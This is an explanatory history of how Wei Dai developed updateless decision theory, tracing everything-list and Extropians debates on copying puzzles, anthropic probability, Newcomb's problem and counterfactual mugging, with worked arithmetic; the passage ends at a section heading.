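# From the everything-list to updateless decision theory: how Wei Dai arrived at UDT

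## The 1997 copying question and the founding of the everything-list

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. In most such theories, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes and then picks the best act. A UDT agent instead chooses the plan that looks best across all the worlds it cares about, and carries out the part that fits its situation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++, proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. He is better known for b-money, a 1998 scheme for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. His route to UDT began with a puzzle about copying people, and understanding that puzzle requires some standard decision theory.

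### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists score an act by its expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, and so does not study, forgetting that studying raises his chance of passing.

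Updating on evidence means dropping the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to one. Someone who hears that a fair die shows an even number drops 1, 3 and 5 and raises the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each.

Theorists disagree about how the probabilities should depend on the act. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent uses the probabilities it would have if it learned that it had done the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it considers only what the act would cause. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has foreseen that you will take only the opaque box, and nothing if the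 predictor has foreseen that you will take both.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the box, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full.

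One-boxers point out that people like them end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even the rich one-boxer would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concede that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, but maintain that the act itself is irrational. The same conflict arises without a predictor when two psychological twins, isolated from each other, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates, but has no effect on whether the other does.

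### A coin, a sleeping pill and a duplicate

Dai was new to the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who expected technology to transform human life, when he posted his question there in September 1997. An experimenter gives you a sleeping pill and then tosses a fair coin. On heads, he makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes the two of you in separate, identical rooms. On tails, he makes no copy and wakes you in one of the rooms. When you wake, how likely is it that you are the copy, and how likely is it that the coin fell heads? If he then tells you that you are the original, how likely is heads?

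Dai saw two candidate sets of answers, which differ in how they spread probability over the three situations in which a person could wake.

| | One-half view | Two-thirds view |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, and you are the original | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, and you are the original | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, and you are the copy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, once you know you are the original | 1/3 | 1/2 |

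Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, took the one-half view. In *Re: copying related probability question*, Yudkowsky (1997) reasoned that you learn nothing about the coin by waking up, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2. That half divides equally between the original and the copy, so you are the copy with probability 1/4. If you then learn that you are the original, you drop that quarter, leaving 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

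Dai preferred the two-thirds view, and his argument started from the case where you know you are the original. In the example Dai (1997) gave in the same thread, you wake with that knowledge, and the experimenter tells you that he tossed a coin in the night and boiled a glass of water if it fell heads. You would surely put heads at 1/2, and you would say the same if heads had led him to store a scan of your brain in a computer. Dai asked why it should matter if heads led the experimenter to build a duplicate in another room. He therefore assumed that heads has probability 1/2 for someone who knows he is the original, and that after heads you are equally likely to be either person. Let H be heads and C be "I am the copy". The probability of "heads and original" is half of P(not C) and also half of P(H), so P(not C) = P(H). Since a copy exists only after heads, P(C) = P(H)/2. P(not C) and P(C)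 must sum to one, so P(H) + P(H)/2 = 1, which gives P(H) = 2/3 and P(C) = 1/3.

Dai admitted the drawback of this view, which is that you go to sleep thinking heads has probability 1/2 and wake thinking it has probability 2/3. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, found it paradoxical to know in advance that a probability will change when the only thing you will learn is that time has passed. He also gave a more extreme example. If you bet on a thousand-to-one longshot overnight and arrange for a million copies of yourself if it wins, then on the two-thirds view you should wake up about a thousand to one sure that you won. Finney tentatively accepted this conclusion.

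Yudkowsky thought the boiled water was a bad comparison, because boiling water could not have made you someone else. He proposed a coin game instead. He tosses a coin, and if it lands heads he tosses a second. If that also lands heads, he gives you $20. You did not get $20, so the first coin landed tails with probability 2/3. The arithmetic is right, but in some runs of his game nobody is told that they missed the $20. In Dai's experiment there is always an original, who can always be told that he is the original. Yudkowsky noticed this difference himself two days later and thought it might be specific to cloning.

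### What the bets showed

Dai added an argument from betting. Someone who assigns heads a probability of 1/3 on learning that he is the original should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But the coin is fair and there is one original per run, so the experimenter makes an average of 75 cents per run. Finney then used the same kind of bet against the two-thirds view, which Dai's argument had seemed to support. A subject who assigns heads a probability of 2/3 on waking should think it fair to win $1.50 on heads and lose $3 on tails, and an experimenter who settles one such bet per run makes the same average profit. Finney concluded that the subject avoids an expected loss on these bets only if he answers 1/2 both before and after learning that he is the original.

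No assignment of probabilities is consistent with both answers. If the probability of heads stays at 1/2 when you learn that you are the original, then you must have been equally likely to be the copy after heads and after tails, but there is no copy after tails. Finney's safe answers are good rules for betting, but they cannot both be degrees of belief that the subject updates in the ordinary way.

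The safe odds also depend on the terms of the bet. If the experimenter bets with everyone who wakes, he pays out $1.50 twice on heads and collects $3 once on tails, so he no longer profits from people who hold the two-thirds view. Yudkowsky said he would bet at even odds after hearing that he was the original, but would stake $200 against $100 on heads if he had heard nothing and every instance was betting. The second bet matches the two-thirds view, even though he had argued for one-half. He called this a paradox because he still could not say what information about the coin he had gained.

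Finney had already met the same split between belief and action. In his second message in the thread, he imagined running the experiment through all 64 sequences of six tosses, with everyone who comes out of one round going into the next. The 64 starting subjects become 729 people, who have seen an average of four heads in six tosses, which supports a 2/3 chance of heads. Yet a subject who stakes $200 against $100 on heads before going to sleep makes a bad bet, because a win leaves two people to share the $100. Finney concluded that you will find a 2/3 chance of heads but must act on a 1/2 chance. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, objected that the winnings need not count as halved, because a man might regard his copy as another part of himself and not mind which of them holds the money. On this view, the right bet depends on what the subject values as well as on the coin.

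### The reference class

Bostrom recognised that the puzzle was related to one he was already working on. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) examined an argument by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. If you draw the ball numbered 7 from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, you should think it holds ten. Likewise, they say, someone who is roughly the sixty-billionth human should lean towards thinking that 100 billion people will ever live, rather than many trillions.

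This is anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, or as this particular observer. Bostrom later named the rule behind it the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anthropic Bias* quotes a formulation from his book in which one reasons as if one were a random member of one's "reference class". The rule can't be applied until that class is defined. Oak trees don't belong to it, since you could not have turned out to be an oak. Bostrom listed candidates ranging from people who have thought about the Doomsday argument to everything conscious, and he knew of no convincing way to choose among them.

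Dai thought the copying question avoided this problem, because the class is clearly your potential clones. With that class, SSA gives the one-half view, in which the coin keeps its even chance and you are a random member of whichever group exists. To get 2/3, you also need the premise that being an observer is some reason to think there are many observers. Bostrom called this premise the self-indication axiom.

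Bostrom replied that the world also contains everyone outside the experiment. To apply his point to Dai's case, suppose the reference class includes N outsiders. After heads, two of its N + 2 members are in the experiment; after tails, one of its N + 1 members is. Finding yourself in the experiment therefore favours heads by 2/(N + 2) to 1/(N + 1). With no outsiders, the ratio is 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. With a thousand, the ratio is 1.998 and the probability rises to almost 2/3. SSA alone can therefore give either answer, depending on whether the reference class includes the outsiders.

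Dai considered outsiders "only a distraction", just as the number of red balls in an urn no longer matters once someone tells you that the ball you drew is not red. Bostrom answered that this assumed the self-indication axiom. He would have liked to believe the axiom, because it refutes the Doomsday argument, but it seemed to make him certain that there are infinitely many observers before he knew anything about the world. Both men's arithmetic was correct, but they disagreed about a starting assumption that no result of the experiment could settle.

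### A list for all possible universes

If every possible universe exists, a great many of them contain someone in exactly your situation, without any experimenter having to copy you. The Extropians were discussing that idea by January 1998, but Dai was not sure their list was the right place for it. On 15 January, he invited them to a new one, the everything-list, in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998). He suggested some topics. What is the set of all possible universes? What probabilities should I give to the various universes I might be in? Why is the future more random than the past? Should we expect, before observing anything, that the universe has many observers, perhaps infinitely many? The last question restated Bostrom's objection to the self-indication axiom as a topic for discussion.

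Dai cited three papers as a basis. One was Bostrom's paper on the Doomsday argument. In "A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything", Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a program that computes all universes. In "Is 'the theory of everything' merely the ultimate ensemble theory?", the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists.

Dai soon returned to the copying question on this larger scale. In June, *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998) compared ways of giving a measure, or weight, to each observer at each moment. One candidate gave every such observer-instant the full weight of its world, which is how the two-thirds view treats the two people who wake after heads. Dai rejected it at once because worlds with huge populations would outweigh all the others. Another candidate divided a world's weight among its observer-instants, as the one-half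 view does. He had reasons for and against each remaining option and did not pick one.

By then Dai had begun to doubt that such probabilities meant anything by themselves. In a March 1998 message, he asked whether probability has any meaning outside a decision theory, and thought it did not (quoted in Finney 1998, *Re: probability and decision theory*). The real question would then be how to choose a decision theory. The candidates could be tested by how well they predict what people do, but that test uses probabilities, which are part of what is being tested. Finney replied that this was not viciously circular, because one could simulate a toy world of evolving replicators and see which way of handling probability wins out. That would explain why people reason as they do, but Dai had also asked how they should reason, and Finney conceded that the usual tools might not work for copying.

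A later exchange supports Dai's suspicion. In August 1999 a subscriber, Christopher Maloney, revived a variant of the puzzle that he thought the list had never resolved, and a reply in the *predictions* thread (1999) considered what the answer would be used for. In the example, you pay $15 on tails and win $10 on heads, and heads also leads to your duplication. If the probability of heads is 2/3, the bet is good when each duplicate receives $10. It is bad when the money arrives before the duplication, because each duplicate ends up with only $5. If the prize is instead a kiss worth $10 to you, the bet is good, because both duplicates keep the whole memory. The probability of heads is the same in all three cases, so you also need to know what each duplicate gets to decide whether to bet.

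Dai's other problem was what a choice could change if all universes exist. Ordinarily, the effects of a choice are the events that would not have happened without it. But if all universes exist, each decision in each universe is a matter of fact, and there is no alternative totality of universes in which you choose otherwise, or choose otherwise more often. In *Re: predictions*, Bostrom (1998) asked in reply why there could not be a totality in which he makes the choice with a different frequency. He did not pursue the question, but went on to show that one can still make predictions. An observer who knows that three people share his memories, and that two of the three are about to see heads, can expect heads with probability 2/3, even though unlimited computing power would let him deduce the answer for certain. This is a sensible account of what to expect, but it does not address what one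 brings about by deciding.

Dai returned to both difficulties for years, and in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001) he proposed doing without anthropic probabilities altogether. In June 2012, nearly three years after the post that introduced UDT, he named ten problems in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012). He wrote the list in retrospect, but the archives support much of it. It opens with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin decides how often a subject wakes with no memory of earlier wakings, and its first link goes to the copying question of 1997. Three of the problems come from the discussions of 1997 and 1998: uncertainty about who or where one is, how to decide if all possible worlds exist, and what decisions are. Logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, has a forerunner in a 1999 Extropians thread, where Dai asked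 whether it makes sense to put probabilities on the answer to a computation one cannot carry out. The list ends with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the subject of his first LessWrong post, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to April 2009.

Other entries concern the design of artificial agents, but Dai wrote in the comments that in 1997 he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. Another commenter doubted that quantum immortality, the idea that one always survives in some branch of the quantum world, belonged among the ten. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood what decisions are. He had once supposed that nobody can change the branches, and that a person making a decision chooses which branch his consciousness continues into.

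## Choosing for every copy: Dai's attempts on the list, 2001 to 2007

In February 2001, Dai proposed a way to choose without first working out who or where one is. His message *no need for anthropic reasoning* describes an oracle, an unconscious machine that answers questions to promote some goal, such as social welfare. Most proposals for the reference class exclude unconscious things, so under them the oracle cannot reason as if it were a random member of the class. It can still decide by simulating all possible worlds and finding every instance of itself that has significant measure and is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen across all the worlds if every instance gave that answer, then gives the answer with the best result.

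Dai thought people could do the same. Someone offered a bet on a coin has indistinguishable instances in worlds where it fell heads and in worlds where it fell tails. He can compare what happens if every instance accepts with what happens if every instance refuses, without asking how likely heads is.

### The price of a ticket

In the copying question of 1997, two people wake after heads and one after tails. Suppose the experimenter offers a ticket to everyone who wakes. The ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin fell heads. Everyone is in the same position, so either all of them buy or none does. If they buy, two people each gain 1 − x dollars after heads, and one person loses x dollars after tails.

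Someone who cares about the copies' total winnings values this policy at ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, and so buys at any price below 2/3. Someone who cares about their average winnings values it at ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, and buys below 1/2. The two prices match the two probabilities that divided the Extropians, but both buyers give the coin an even chance. They disagree about whether two people winning a dollar is twice as good as one person winning it. Finney had already used the average in 1997, when he divided a bet's result among the copies.

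Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, later built a theory on this idea. His *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) makes the same calculation for Sleeping Beauty, then adds outsiders whose welfare also counts in the average. With N outsiders, the copying ticket breaks even when 2(1 − x)/(N + 2) = x/(N + 1), which gives x = 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4). This is the probability of heads that SSA gives when the reference class includes N outsiders. The choice of reference class, which Bostrom could not settle, thus becomes a choice about whose welfare to average.

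Selfish people also face the question, because they have to decide what counts as themselves. Armstrong considers a machine that creates one person or two, depending on a coin toss. A person who cares only about her own body, and is indifferent to worlds where that body never exists, will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays out if two people are created. If she regards whoever is created alone as herself, she will pay only up to 1/2.

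Armstrong also extended the method to agents who are not identical. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. Two identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which confirms the belief. If they believe they will choose differently, they will both defect, which refutes the belief. An agent that follows his theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. He describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It determines what Sleeping Beauty should pay but not the probability of heads, because Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

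### Whether measure is a matter of taste

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the everything-list, did not think Dai had got rid of anthropic probabilities. The oracle looks for instances "with significant measure", so the proposal already relies on measure. Any reasonable goal, he argued, depends on how much measure different conscious thoughts have. To bet on the coin, you need to know whether thoughts like "I saw heads" have more measure than thoughts like "I saw tails", and their share of the total works much like a probability. He also pointed out that people use anthropic reasoning to find things out, whereas they use a decision theory to choose what to do.

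Dai replied that one can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. A goal might ignore consciousness, or treat thoughts inside a simulation differently from thoughts outside it. He thought such goals might be unusual but were not ill-defined or self-defeating, and he saw no other test of reasonableness. As for finding things out, he held, much as he had in 1998, that anthropic reasoning cannot be separated from a decision theory, because if a belief has no effect on what you do, you might as well believe anything.

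Two weeks after the oracle message, Dai gave an example in which anthropic reasoning seems to cost people money. Alice and Bob have temporary amnesia and sit in identical virtual rooms. Button 1 loses $9. Button 2 wins $10 for Alice and loses $10 for Bob. If each player is equally likely to be either person, button 2 has an expected value of zero, so it is better. But suppose Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it far more measure. Anyone who is therefore more than 95 per cent sure of being Bob will press button 1. If the game is then repeated with the payoffs and the hardware swapped, both players press button 1 again and each loses $18 in total. They would have broken even by pressing button 2 both times.

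Mallah saw no paradox. He argued that players who knew about the second round would press button 2, and that players who did not care about each other would be in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is no surprise that both do badly. His answer is sound, but it relies on judging the two rounds together, which is closer to the oracle's method than to having players ask in each room who they probably are.

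In December, Dai went further and asked why anyone should care about measure. *relevance of the real measure* (Dai, 2001) gives an example with only two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. They have the same history until an experiment comes out differently in each. You can bet $10 at even odds on the outcome that occurs in A. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Someone who cares only about what happens in B will refuse it, and Dai could not see what mistake that person makes.

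Finney answered that measure is tied to experience. He said you are likely to find yourself in A, just as a gambler is likely to see an outcome that has a 90 per cent chance, and will usually be sorry if he planned only for the other one. Dai thought the comparison failed. In a single universe, evolution would eliminate people who plan for the unlikely outcome. In the multiverse, someone who cares about B does very well in B, while someone who cares about A does well in A. Finney said that each of us is still more likely to encounter the worlds with high measure, because "that is what measure means". Dai replied that never observing a world is no reason to disregard it, since people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see.

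He then proposed an alternative to the list's usual view, in which all possible universes exist but there is no objective measure on them. A person's measure is instead part of his utility function and expresses how much he cares about each universe. This makes the preference for B coherent, but Finney pointed out that if measure is only a degree of concern, a theory that all universes exist no longer predicts what anyone will see. Dai accepted this because he thought a prediction has no meaning until a decision theory gives it a use.

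### A television and a stereo

In June 2002, Dai used the oracle's method to attack SSA. *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai 2002) began with four copies who guess a digit of pi in return for pleasant experiences. SSA seemed to require them to prefer two identical very pleasant experiences to one very pleasant experience and a different, slightly less pleasant one, even if they valued variety. Finney thought the preference for variety was irrational. He argued that the twentieth apple is worth less than the first because you are sick of apples by then, but if you live in twenty universes you should eat your favourite fruit in all of them. Dai disagreed, and noticed that he could avoid the issue by letting the copies win prizes for one person.

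He simplified the example in July, in *SSA and game theory*. A and B are copies of a subject and share his preferences. Each must choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy he is. A's choice decides whether the subject wins a good television or a worse one, and B's choice decides whether he also wins a stereo or a good television. Taken singly, the subject likes the good television best and the stereo least, but he would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. To make this concrete, let the good television be worth 10 by itself, the worse one 8 and the stereo 6, and let the pairs have these values:

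| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | Good television and stereo: 16 | Two good televisions: 13 |
| A chooses 2 | Worse television and stereo: 14 | Worse television and good television: 12 |

In his original argument, Dai supposed that a believer in SSA would consider himself equally likely to be A or B and add up the prizes he might win. Option 1 would then be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and option 2 would be worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so he would choose option 2. But both copies reason alike, so the subject would get two televisions, worth 12. Someone who thinks of himself as A and B at once compares 16 with 12 and chooses option 1. (Dai's message twice has "option 2" here, but his payoffs require option 1.)

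Dai withdrew the argument because he had left out game theory. Each copy's choice affects what the other's prize is worth, so each has to take the other's choice into account. Suppose you expect the other copy to choose option 1. If you do the same, the subject gets 16 whoever you are. If you choose option 2, he gets 14 if you are A and 13 if you are B, an average of 13.5. You would lose by switching alone, so both copies choosing option 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing option 2 is not an equilibrium with these numbers, because a copy that switches to option 1 raises the average from 12 to 13.5. With other numbers it could be one, and Dai suggested that the copies would then coordinate on the better equilibrium, either in advance or tacitly. The believer in SSA therefore also chooses option 1, and the example gives no reason to reject SSA.

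### The Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma

The method of considering yourself to be everyone at once also gave the right answer, but Dai had lost confidence in it. His counterexample was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither player remembers whether he is A or B. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A player who considers himself to be both people will compare one year each with five years each, and cooperate. Dai thought this was wrong when the players have different interests. If the other player cooperates, you serve one year if you cooperate and three months if you defect, whether you are A or B, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

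Finney asked what the amnesia was for, since the payoffs are the same for both players and knowing your name would not change your choice. He also asked whether someone who knew that he was about to be copied, and that his copies would play this game, should firmly decide beforehand to cooperate. The next day, he sharpened the objection by supposing that the players are two runs of the same deterministic program. The other player is then no freer to choose differently from you than your mirror image is, so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and mutual cooperation is the better one. He argued that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong test, because it depends on what would happen if only one player deviated.

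Finney applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the subject is a program, and the experimenter predicts its choice by running it once, rewinding it, filling the boxes and running it again. The subject cannot tell which run it is in. If it is in the first, its choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty. Finney thought that a 50 per cent chance of being in the first run might justify even a causal theorist in taking one box. If the subject in either run cares about the final winnings, taking one box gains an expected ½ × $1,000,000 from the possibility that this is the first run and gives up an expected ½ × $1,000 from the possibility that it is the second. The argument depends on the predictor running a copy of the subject, so it does not cover a predictor who merely knows the subject well.

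Finney's objection applies to identical programs, while Dai's example was about two people who had only lost their memories, so Finney and Dai could each be right about his own case. But Dai had given no rule for telling the cases apart. Yudkowsky was working on a more general version of Finney's idea, and in a message of May 2003 he recommended acting as if your decision controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents your decision system, not just one physical instance of it. He credited Dai with the simpler rule of comparing the multiverse given that you choose A with the multiverse given that you choose B.

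### The framework of August 2002

Dai put the game theory into a general framework, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 11 August 2002. The framework drew partly on a paper by the economist Barton Lipman about agents with logical uncertainty, which Dai (2002) had recommended to the list in April in *decision theory papers*. Dai needed such agents because he thought that someone who knew every logical truth about a multiverse of all consistent universes could not make decisions.

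The framework tests whether a strategy a is an equilibrium. It assumes that you follow a at every observer-moment you might be at, and calculates the expected utility of switching to a strategy a′ at one of them. In slightly simplified notation,

EU(a′) = Σ P(s) × Pm(m, s) × Pc(c, s) × u(s′, m′),

where the sum runs over all s, m and c, and the terms have these meanings:

- s is a complete description of the multiverse, and P(s) is your probability that it is true, assuming that you choose a at all the observer-moments you might be at. Some of the descriptions may be inconsistent, since you cannot always tell.
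- m is an observer-moment you might be at if s is true, and Pm(m, s) is the probability that you are there.
- c is a consequence function. It takes m and a′ and returns s′, the multiverse as it would be if m chose a′ while the others kept to a, together with m′, the moment in s′ that corresponds to m. Pc(c, s) is the probability that c is the correct function.
- u(s′, m′) is the value of s′ to someone at m′.

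The strategy a passes the test if no alternative a′ has a higher expected utility. The Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma has two observer-moments, each with probability ½. When a is cooperation, switching to defection reduces the sentence from one year to three months at either moment, so cooperation fails. When a is defection, switching increases the sentence from five years to ten, so defection passes. The formula gives Dai the answer he wanted, but its consequence function does what Finney had criticised, changing one player's choice while holding the others fixed, even when they are running the same program.

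Dai left most of the terms open. He did not know how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody can prove, or how to derive the consequence functions, where "all the causality stuff goes". He also remarked that a change in Pm can be offset by a change in u. If you halve the probability of being at some observer-moment and double the value of what happens there, the product is the same, so you cannot decide how likely you are to be someone without also deciding how much you care about what happens to them.

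Two days later he gave an example based on Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists they need no experiment to decide between two theories because the one with more observers is almost certainly true. In Dai's version, one theory implies a single copy of you and the other implies a trillion. Each copy can pay $1 for the experiment. A copy that skips it and assumes there are a trillion copies loses $x if there is only one. Let L be how bad it is for one copy to lose $1, and N how bad it is for a trillion copies to lose $1 each.

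If you think of yourself as all the copies and give the theories equal probability, you are indifferent when losing $x is as bad as L + N. If you think of yourself as one copy, with probability q of being in the small world, you are indifferent when L = q(L + N), so q = L/(L + N). If a trillion losses are a trillion times as bad as one, q is about one in a trillion, as the self-indication axiom implies. If the losses of identical copies are no worse than a single loss, q is 1/2. Dai concluded that q is partly a value judgement. He noticed that the derivation assumes a lost dollar is equally bad for you in either world. He found his conclusion somewhat unsatisfactory but thought it might be the best available.

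### Deciding from inside mathematics

By 2006 Dai had a simpler picture. In Dai (2006), *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, the decision maker is itself part of a mathematical structure, and ideally takes five steps:

1. Identify the structure that corresponds to itself at this moment.
2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those it cares about.
4. For each option, deduce what taking it would imply for each of those structures.
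5. Take the option whose consequences it likes best overall.

The procedure doesn't require the decision maker to determine which of the structures physically exist or where in them it probably is. Dai thought the decision maker had no way to find out which structures exist, and that even if it did find out, it would have no obligation to stop caring about the others.

Brent Meeker, another subscriber, objected that this decision maker seems to stand outside the mathematics and choose what happens in it. Dai replied that the decision maker is a structure that cares and decides. He argued that such a structure could not simply deduce its own choice, because if there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, one could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite. This rules out a method that works for every agent, but some agents might still be able to deduce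 their own choices. An agent that does so will have trouble with the fourth step, which requires working out the consequences of options it knows it will not take.

The following year, Dai explained why he had given up a theory of his own from 1999, which Finney called UD+ASSA. In this theory, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal distribution (UD), which favours things with short descriptions. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The ten equally likely outcomes contain 100 copies in total, 91 of them in the outcome where the die landed on 0. You should therefore be 91 per cent confident of 0, yet you should guess that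 it is not 0, because your family is then supported in nine outcomes out of ten.

Finney did not think this refuted the probability. He argued that if the copies lived apart for a few days and became 91 different people, it would be compelling to think that you were one of them, yet you would still guess the other way for your family's sake. Dai asked why one should calculate a probability only to ignore it. Another subscriber, Stathis Papaioannou, pointed out that a selfish reward would change the problem. If each copy wins a prize for itself, guessing 0 yields an average of 9.1 prizes, against 0.9 for the other guess. The 91 per cent then seems relevant again, but the choice still follows from counting prizes. In the second part, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai added that there are infinitely many universal distributions, one for each universal computer, and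 no apparent reason to prefer any of them. He no longer needed an objective distribution, because his approach did not involve random draws.

Much of this went into UDT. Like the oracle, the algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) looks for every place where the worlds it cares about run it on the same input. It then chooses one output for all of them. Its weights on worlds are part of its preferences, as Dai had proposed in 2001, and it is uncertain about logic, as in 2002. He dropped the test for equilibrium and the probability of being at a particular observer-moment. He also dropped utilities that depend on which observer-moment one is at, a step he later came to doubt. As Finney had urged, two programs that always give the same output no longer count as separate players.

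## Counterfactual mugging and the 2009 post that proposed UDT

In March 2009, five months before Dai proposed UDT, LessWrong regular Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle that shows how updating can change a choice. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a being called Omega, which predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. It fell tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had fallen heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had not heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Do you pay?

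An agent that updates on the coin having fallen tails refuses to pay. It no longer considers the possibility of heads, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, although they disagree about Newcomb's problem. Paying cannot cause the coin to have fallen heads, and it is not evidence that the agent will receive $10,000, because the agent already knows that it won't.

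Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to pay if the coin landed tails. An agent that pays after tails has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while one that refuses has an expected gain of nothing. The agent would therefore have bound itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it turns Omega down. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. He also assumes that the coin is deterministic, so that no counterpart of the agent gets the $10,000 in another quantum branch.

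The AI researcher Gary Drescher had already discussed a similar case in his book *Good and Real*. In his variant of Newcomb's problem, the large box is empty, and he argued that leaving the $1,000 behind is still rational.

### Choosing the output of a program

Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August. He asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y. Saying "run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

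Suppose S returns Y rather than Z on input X. Any program that calls S with input X will then receive Y, which can affect what the program does next. Other programs may contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or the first bit of that output, and the choice of Y affects them too. Dai called these effects logical consequences. No agent with limited computing power can work them all out, so he assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each consequence is.

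Dai treated the physical world as a program that contains S, so the agent can return the output that makes this program run the way the agent likes best. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, its designer gives it a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U, which assigns a value to a whole list of execution histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on, one for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, the designer can instead give each program its own weight and utility function, and the weights work like probabilities.

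For each possible output Y, the mathematical intuition produces P_Y, a probability distribution over lists of histories on the supposition that S returns Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the lists of histories.

The agent uses X to identify which calls to S it is answering, but it does not use X to change the weights of the programs. If a program never calls S with input X and does not depend on the result in any other way, its history will be the same whatever Y is. The agent can ignore that program when comparing outputs, without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

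### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. (He swapped heads and tails; Nesov's version is kept here.) The AI starts with $100. On tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On heads, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each run has weight ½, and the AI values every dollar equally. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are these:

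| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI pays because paying yields $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure. An agent that updated on "tails" would ignore the heads column, compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse.

The predictor can be imperfect, since Dai required only that paying make the prediction "give $100" more likely by a large enough margin. Suppose the prediction is right with probability a, whatever S returns. Paying is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a. Refusing is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − a)) = 5,100 − 5,000a. Paying is better when 10,000a > 5,050, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.5% of the time.

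The result depends on how the AI values money. If its utility were the logarithm of its balance, a balance of zero would be infinitely bad, and an AI with only $100 would refuse to pay no matter how large the prize was.

### When updating does no harm

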